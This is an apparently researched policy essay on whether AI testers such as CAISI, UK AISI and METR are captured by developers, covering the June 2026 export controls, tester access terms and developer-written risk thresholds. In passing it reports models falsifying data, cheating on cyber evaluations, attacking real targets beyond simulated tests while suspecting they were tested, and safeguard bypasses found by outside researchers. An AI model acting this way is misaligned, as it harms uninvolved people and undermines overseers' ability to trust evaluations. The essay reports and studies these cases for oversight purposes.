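The same statement gave CAISI real testing work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory", since CAISI was meant to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. A narrow list of serious risks isn't a sign of capture, because a small office has to set priorities. The word "demonstrable" matters more, because a tester who has to demonstrate a risk before taking it seriously will be late to address any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

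The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes the AI industry. In March 2026 it opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to promote exports of American AI. By July the center was also helping AI companies sell to federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. The Commerce Secretary therefore oversees one office that helps developers sell their models and another that looks for faults in those models. Nobody has shown that the first office has influenced the second, but an unfavorable CAISI report on a leading model would be awkward for both offices.

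Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry, citing its role as industry's point of contact. This is a fair description of CAISI's position, but showing that the position had changed a result would require comparing CAISI's findings with another evaluator's on the same model.

In Britain, UK AISI spent its early years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also responsible for helping the technology sector grow. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. On the same day, ministers announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic about using AI in public services. In July they signed another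 with OpenAI, which covered possible investment in data centres and sharing technical information with UK AISI.

A minister who wants a company to build a data centre has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Yet UK AISI has kept finding flaws in both companies' models. The memoranda may matter more if UK AISI ever has to recommend against a release, which would harm a developer much more than a list of flaws to fix.

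The EU AI Office is responsible for both promoting and policing AI. The European Commission set it up in 2024 inside its digital policy directorate, with separate units for enforcing the AI Act and supporting AI innovation, which report to the same leadership. This separation protects the staff who examine a model, but the decision to fine its developer would still reach people who are also responsible for European AI investment. However, most frontier developers are American, so an official who wants European companies to grow might be tempted to treat the largest developers harshly.

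### The June 2026 export controls

CAISI's parent department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, the American government's strongest action against a frontier developer so far. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

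Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, instead reports that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

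Senior officials, including Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met to decide on a response. On 12 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took three calls from administration officials, who wanted the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to Nolan. Lutnick then sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

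The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. According to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A published CAISI evaluation could have helped outsiders decide between these accounts, but the administration stopped CAISI from publishing that month.

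CAISI's part in the decision is also in dispute. A person close to Anthropic claimed that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Transformer reported that the centre's director held technical meetings with Anthropic three days after the order, but saw little sign that CAISI's tests had influenced the outcome. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a review.

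These accounts can all be true if CAISI supplied facts and others made the decision. None of the accounts describes CAISI recommending the order. Kessler had a reason to make the order look technical, and Anthropic's allies had a reason to make it look arbitrary.

### Capture or political control?

The order was hardly capture by Anthropic, which lost its best products for more than two weeks. No account shows that Jassy or a rival asked for a ban, so the main basis for arguing that someone else captured the process is that Jassy's call led to the order. Amazon stood to lose money on its investment if Anthropic suffered, and Nolan's sources said Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's models.

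Political control fits better. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. That quarrel doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, because officials may have been frightened by a flaw in a model that its own maker had described as dangerous. Two weeks later they also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, to limit the release of its next model.

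Industry had more room to influence how the order ended. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the only public source for CAISI's assessment, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

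The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, on Mondaq, that the Commerce Department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls were built for goods and information that cross borders, while these models stay in the United States and customers use them remotely.

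Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't follow the voluntary testing process. A developer facing that threat will probably cooperate with testers. It will also want allies in the White House, because a few officials can impose or lift a ban by private letter. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Political control can therefore make capture easier, since a company needs to win over only those few officials.

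### Where else CAISI could go

Members of Congress and the administration have discussed where in government to put CAISI. Rep. Jay Obernolte wanted to make it permanent by law, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supported him but wanted it to focus on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but keep it in the Commerce Department. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would order a study of such a move. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered other departments because Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety.

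In October the administration was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said in November that officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that Congress create a new expert agency for technology.

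| Possible home | What it offers | Conflict it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, as now | Experience in measurement and standards | Parent department promotes AI exports |
| Elsewhere in Commerce | More standing within the department | The same |
| Energy Department | National security expertise and supercomputers | Has computing agreements with AI companies |
| War Department | Knowledge of military uses | Buys AI and has quarrelled with a developer over its use |
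| State Department | Expertise in diplomacy | Diplomatic aims could colour findings on foreign or American models |
| White House | Direct access to decisions | Closest to political control |
| New agency | Could have safety as its only mission | Would have to build expertise and political support |

A new agency with a single mission would best address the dual-mandate problem, but it would still be exposed to politics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party, but President Trump still dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The White House is the worst option if the aim is credible findings. It would put the evaluators next to the officials who negotiated with Anthropic in June, and it would not reduce developers' access to those officials.

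### The case for keeping the roles together

One argument for a combined agency is expertise. In 1974 the people who understood reactors mostly worked for the AEC or the industry, so the NRC had to start with the AEC's staff. AI evaluators also learn from joint research with developers. But this only requires contact with engineers, which a government can arrange without making the evaluators responsible for the industry's success.

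Access to models is a stronger argument for combining the two roles while testing remains voluntary, because developers might share less with an agency they saw as hostile. In the May 2026 announcement that described its role as industry's point of contact, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

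The best argument for having one agency both promote and police an industry is that a regulator blamed for every accident, and given no credit for useful products, has a reason to refuse too much. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of this. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. The NRC now has to consider what the public loses when it delays a reactor, but it still has no duty to promote reactors.

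An AI law could divide the work in a similar way. The testing body would report what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and a separate decision-maker would weigh those findings against the benefits of release and publish its reasons. Officials might still be too generous to a developer, but they would have to overrule the testing body's findings openly instead of hoping for softer ones.

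## What testers depend on developers for

A testing body with no duty to promote AI would still depend on developers for the models it tests. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the extent of this dependence. OpenAI published UK AISI's findings, and some of the terms on which UK AISI worked, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model.

### One evaluation, step by step

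Developers save many versions of a model during training and choose which one a tester gets. The card describes the version that Apollo Research, a private evaluator that also tested Astra, received as near-final and representative. An outsider can hardly confirm this, because only the developer has all the versions to compare.

Developers also decide how much time testers get. Apollo had three days. The card doesn't include UK AISI's testing time, but UK AISI reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. UK AISI couldn't finish the monitoring tests in which Astra works through tasks on its own, so it made no claim about how well anyone could monitor the model overall.

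Testers need developers to give them fast access as well as enough days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and with 500 runs, a 43% chance. OpenAI gave Apollo fast access for two of the three days. A developer could hide rare misbehaviour by slowing a tester's access, without shortening the testing period or refusing a request.

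If a model runs on the developer's computers, testers can switch off its safeguards only with the developer's consent. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because it is a "trusted testing partner". Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements also provide for reduced or disabled safeguards.

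Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it may learn why a model misbehaved or whether it suspected a test. UK AISI read at least some of Astra's raw reasoning. Apollo could read it on two of its three days. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI found that OpenAI's interface often failed to deliver summaries of the reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. UK AISI intends to use these summaries to monitor its cyber evaluations, so a fault in OpenAI's service could leave it unable to supervise its own tests.

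The model usually runs on the developer's machines. AI Tech Connect reports that UK AISI now does most of its evaluation work on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol built with £225 million of government money. Isambard-AI can run a simulated network, or any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, but it can't run Astra unless OpenAI hands over the weights. UK AISI used OpenAI's interface for at least part of its work, and a company that hosts a model can in principle see the questions testers put to it. Testers can see much less of what the company does. UK AISI warned that one of its maths results might be too high because Astra could have been trained on the problems, which only someone with the training data could check.

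Few evaluators see a developer's internal records. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, needed them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and pointed them out, so they received a more complete set, but only on the last visit. A less experienced team might have missed the gaps.

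Finally, testers can depend on developers to publish their results. In UK AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked outside targets without being asked to in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently in reality. OpenAI included all this in the card but left it out of the opening summary, which calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, notes that the launch announcement also omitted the independent findings. A developer that publishes a tester's results in full can therefore still influence how many people notice them.

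### The tests that went wrong in July 2026

In late July, UK AISI was comparing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access and without the developers' classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

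AISI accepted part of the blame. It had no live monitoring built for the test, had misconfigured some of the instructions, and had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In a separate failure that month, a misconfigured test at Irregular, a private tester, let an OpenAI model break into a real website that it apparently misidentified as part of the exercise.

OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. This was a sensible response to two such failures, but it also means that the company under test would help decide how hard outsiders may test it.

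Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models in July, and they later resumed. The company had a plausible safety reason, given what Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's test. But testers had no legal right to continue, and outsiders would struggle to tell a pause for safety from a pause to avoid a bad result. Under the American AI Security Act, a pause of a few weeks could use up most of the government's 30-day review unless the law suspended the deadline.

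OpenAI's response suggests that a tester doesn't always lose access after an embarrassing report. OpenAI learned of UK AISI's findings on 3 August, and its own post of 4 August links to UK AISI's account, so OpenAI had little time to ask for changes. It still let UK AISI test Astra before the September release, with a new evaluation based on the kind of behaviour seen in July. But this one case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a tester whose findings threatened a launch.

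### What the testers control

UK AISI depends least on developers in its choice of tests. It has 95 narrow cyber tasks and several simulated networks, and can test rival models on the same ones. On its expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither company's own comparison would have been as credible, since each would have had a reason to pick tasks that suited its own model.

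UK AISI also writes its own testing software. It released the main program, Inspect, publicly in 2024, and evaluators elsewhere now use it. AISI has since added free tools for isolating agents during tests and for reading the records of what they did, as well as parts of its internal research software. Open software lets another laboratory repeat a test, which helps with the back-checks described earlier.

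Some of the tools still come from developers. UK AISI tested Astra with an internal version of Inspect Petri, a program in which one AI model questions another and a third judges the answers. Petri began at Anthropic, which used it to check its own Claude models and gave it to a new nonprofit, Meridian Labs, in May 2026, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. A tester that uses a developer's model as questioner or judge still depends on that developer. AI Tech Connect reports that UK AISI used a Claude model to simulate the environment in a study of four models, three of which were also Claude models. If so, a blind spot shared by the Claude models could have affected the results, although UK AISI could check for this by repeating some runs with another company's model.

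The choice of how much computing to allow an agent also has large effects. UK AISI has found that raising the cap changes the agent's measured ability, according to the summary of a mid-2026 study. A tester that has a small budget or relies on free access from the developer may therefore underestimate a model without anyone intending it.

Public testers have published many findings that developers would have preferred to avoid. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the first joint American and British test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, found that people could trick the model into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to get past the defences of the best-protected systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, and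 the findings on Mythos 5 and Astra followed within weeks.

These reports are evidence against strong capture, but some are stronger evidence than others. A high hacking score can help a developer by advertising a powerful model to customers who want cyber defence. UK AISI's report that Mythos Preview had improved significantly at simulated attacks is therefore weaker evidence of independence than its finding that a safeguard failed. Outsiders also see only what testers chose, or were free, to publish, so they could hardly tell if UK AISI had withheld five findings for each one it released.

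The stakes were also modest. OpenAI released Astra on the same day that it published UK AISI's criticism, so the finding didn't delay the release. Having criticism published is weaker evidence of a tester's independence than recommending against a launch and keeping access afterwards.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

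Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. The unnamed sources are hard to check. The firmest evidence is a contract seen by Reuters that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in AI a fact may be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. For instance, the amount of computing used to train a model interests competitors and helps an evaluator estimate what the model can do.

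METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack is a rare case of evaluators describing this pressure themselves. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting it. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

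This is the best direct evidence so far that dependence on access affects what testers write, and OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone for that to happen. The evaluators may also have judged correctly, because a harsher report could have left the public with no outside investigation of the next incident. A legislature could change that calculation by making such investigations compulsory, but this would carry its own risks.

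METR has nonetheless published a blunt criticism based on a developer's private material. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It gave METR non-public documents, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not assert that the risk was high. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that it was not trying to punish METR for the criticism.

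In the United States, the government has restricted publication more than the developers have. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the terms of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A month later, the administration stopped CAISI's public assessment reports, though CAISI kept testing.

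The stop may not cover everything. In late July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. One report doesn't establish a policy, but if the public could read CAISI's findings on foreign models and not on American ones, it would get a flattering picture of American developers even if every test were sound.

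In August the White House decided to keep its updated framework for voluntary testing secret as well. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, by Juan Londoño of the free-market Cato Institute, draws on an Axios report to list what the public won't learn, including which companies the framework covers, what criteria testers use, and which "trusted partners" get early access to models. Londoño accepts secrecy about details that would help an attacker but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

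His objection is strong. The invited companies presumably know the criteria, while their competitors, Congress and outside researchers don't, so only the companies could tell if the tests became easier. Secrecy also makes false accusations harder to answer, because an honest tester would have no published standard to cite. Critics can suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and revenge when it blocks one, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

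### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve testers' lack of information. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

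Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic assigns evaluators to tiers, so one that wants to move up has a reason to please it.

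| Tester and subject | Length of access | Type of access | Who could review the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's alignment and monitoring tests of GPT-6 Astra | "Limited" | Model and some raw reasoning | Published in OpenAI's card |
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Near-final model; visible reasoning for two days | Published in OpenAI's card |
| UK AISI's cyber tests, July 2026 | | Cyber classifiers off | |
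| CAISI on Google, Microsoft and xAI models | | Before and after release; safeguards reportedly reduced or off | US government, which stopped publication |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days over three visits | Transcripts, with a fuller set on the last visit | OpenAI commented and redacted |
| SecureBio on Anthropic's August risk report | | One chapter | Anthropic must approve |
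| METR inside Anthropic | | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | METR decides; Anthropic can redact set categories |

Blank cells mark terms that the accounts named above omit. The length of access is missing most often, although developers could disclose it without revealing trade secrets.

An embedded team could avoid some of the trouble METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, since people who use a company's systems every day are more likely to know which records should exist. They can also talk to staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This openness is the main benefit of the arrangement, but it is also a concern because an evaluator who eats lunch with the risk team every day may find it harder to write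 that the team's work is inadequate.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. That precedent gives reason for concern. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed. His confidential 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to banks, feared speaking up and watered down their findings to reach consensus. They needed the banks' cooperation to get information, and believed that being friendly would get them more of it. One person told Beim of seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

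Beim relied on interviews after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices, so he couldn't show that working inside the banks caused the deference. He also blamed the New York Fed's own hierarchy, which discouraged dissent wherever people worked. But the motive he described, staying friendly to keep getting information, closely resembles the one METR and Redwood acknowledged after six days at OpenAI.

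Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison with banks is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic because the company invited it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotate them, while six people at a frontier developer would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his staffing comparison doesn't depend on that. The problem he describes is what Wagner calls information capture.

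Measures to protect trade secrets could make cultural capture more likely. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. That limits leaks, but the colleagues best placed to challenge the team's judgement can't see what it is judging. Reuters reported that developers and evaluators have discussed two further rules. One would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, leaving the evaluator with nothing to compare that company with. The other would have company employees observe the embedded team. An employee with doubts about a model would be unlikely to voice them in front of such an observer. METR, by contrast, has asked to interview staff privately.

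Rotating the embedded staff, as Krell says banks' regulators do, would limit how close they grow to their hosts, but some knowledge would be lost. Letting someone outside the company read the full draft would help more, because that person could ask why a harsh sentence in the first version was softened in the last. A columnist in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide disputed redactions, while the developer may correct errors and supply evidence. The reviewer would have to be someone the developer did not choose or pay.

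In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal legislation to include embedded evaluators as one of five elements. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September also calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter listing minimum conditions, among them broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR meet several of these conditions, but Anthropic wrote the terms and can change them for the next evaluator.

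## Government use of developers' own risk thresholds and test methods

An evaluator with full access can report what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and so far developers have mostly made that decision. They wrote the first risk thresholds into their own safety frameworks, and several governments have since built those frameworks into law.

### Where each text draws the line

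Nearly every framework covers help with biological weapons, so this is a good risk to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

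OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) also separates novices from experts. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets its threshold at help that lets people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale.

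Similar-looking thresholds can produce different results if they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's October 2024 threshold for people with basic scientific training used online resources from 2023 as its baseline, according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The current version doesn't specify a year. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, 10% with 2023 tools and 20% with a new model. The model would quadruple their success rate relative to the 2021 baseline but only double it relative to the 2023 baseline.

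The American laws and bills define a harm rather than an ability. California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June 2026 House draft largely followed the state laws' definition.

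A tester can't apply such a definition directly, because a figure of 50 deaths doesn't specify what score on a virology test is too high. Someone has to decide which model abilities would create that risk, and in California the developer does. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, likewise has each developer define its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached.

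The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them. The requirements could set a threshold for biological risk, or they could leave the threshold to developers and specify only which headings a framework must contain.

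| Text | Line for help with biological weapons | Who wrote it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic training; for new weapons, a substitute for rare specialists | Anthropic | Its board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to a novice with a known threat; enabling an expert to develop a new one | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board |
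| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds harm on a severe scale | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Tiers that each developer defines | Independent experts wrote the Code; developers write the tiers | The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code; developers can revise their tiers |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; developers choose the matching ability | California's legislature; developers | The legislature; developers |
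| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Members of Congress; developers, within federal minimum requirements | Congress; the Under Secretary; developers |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Neither appears to have published one | | |

The blank cells matter for capture because public testers publish measurements, or did until the White House stopped CAISI, but leave others to decide which measurement should delay a release.

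### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and to check whether their models had passed them (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). The companies agreed to take advice from their home governments where appropriate, but chose the thresholds themselves.

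The EU Code followed in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission gave the companies that would have to follow it separate workshops with the drafters. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois then passed laws that took the same approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

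In announcing Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws, and it counted the European and state rules as a success. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. The developers' influence on the law is therefore well established, but influence alone isn't capture. A legislature that served the developers could have left the frameworks voluntary, but SB 53 exposed developers to fines for ignoring their frameworks, when previously they had risked only embarrassment.

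People have also moved between the groups that shaped these laws and the companies the laws cover. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 California report that first outlined the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and government checks it. He has since joined Anthropic, as the Carnegie report discloses. Nothing suggests that he expected the job while working on the California report. Still, a state deciding whether to change the approach should also consult people who have neither designed it nor worked for the companies it covers.

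### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check for compliance, meaning whether a developer followed its own framework, or for adequacy, meaning whether following it would keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if more than half of a group of untrained volunteers complete a laboratory planning exercise with the model's help. The developer runs the test on time, and 45% succeed, compared with 10% of volunteers who have only a search engine. It publishes the result and releases the model without the extra safeguards, as its framework allows. An auditor who checks only compliance with the framework has to pass the company, but one who judges whether the framework is adequate would probably fail it for requiring no extra safeguards on a model that makes success four and a half times as likely.

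In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's change log that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The delay hardly mattered, and anyone could have found it by checking the dates. The missing techniques were more serious because they could have made a model look safer than it was, but only someone who knows how to test models would notice their absence. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

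Most outside checks so far deal with compliance. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outsiders can separately review the reasoning in the company's risk reports, but its policy requires this only when a report on an extremely capable model is significantly redacted, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum standard for risk thresholds.

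Congress has considered going further. Under the June House draft, licensed evaluators would have checked compliance twice a year and assessed whether the framework was adequate, ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act would keep the adequacy assessment only for very large developers. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

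If a law punishes developers only for breaking their own promises, they can protect themselves by promising less. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate, but a company can easily fall short of a commitment to 500 attempts per task. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so an ambitious promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force unless the company repeats it there.

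### When the author moves the line

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if neither condition was met. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model.

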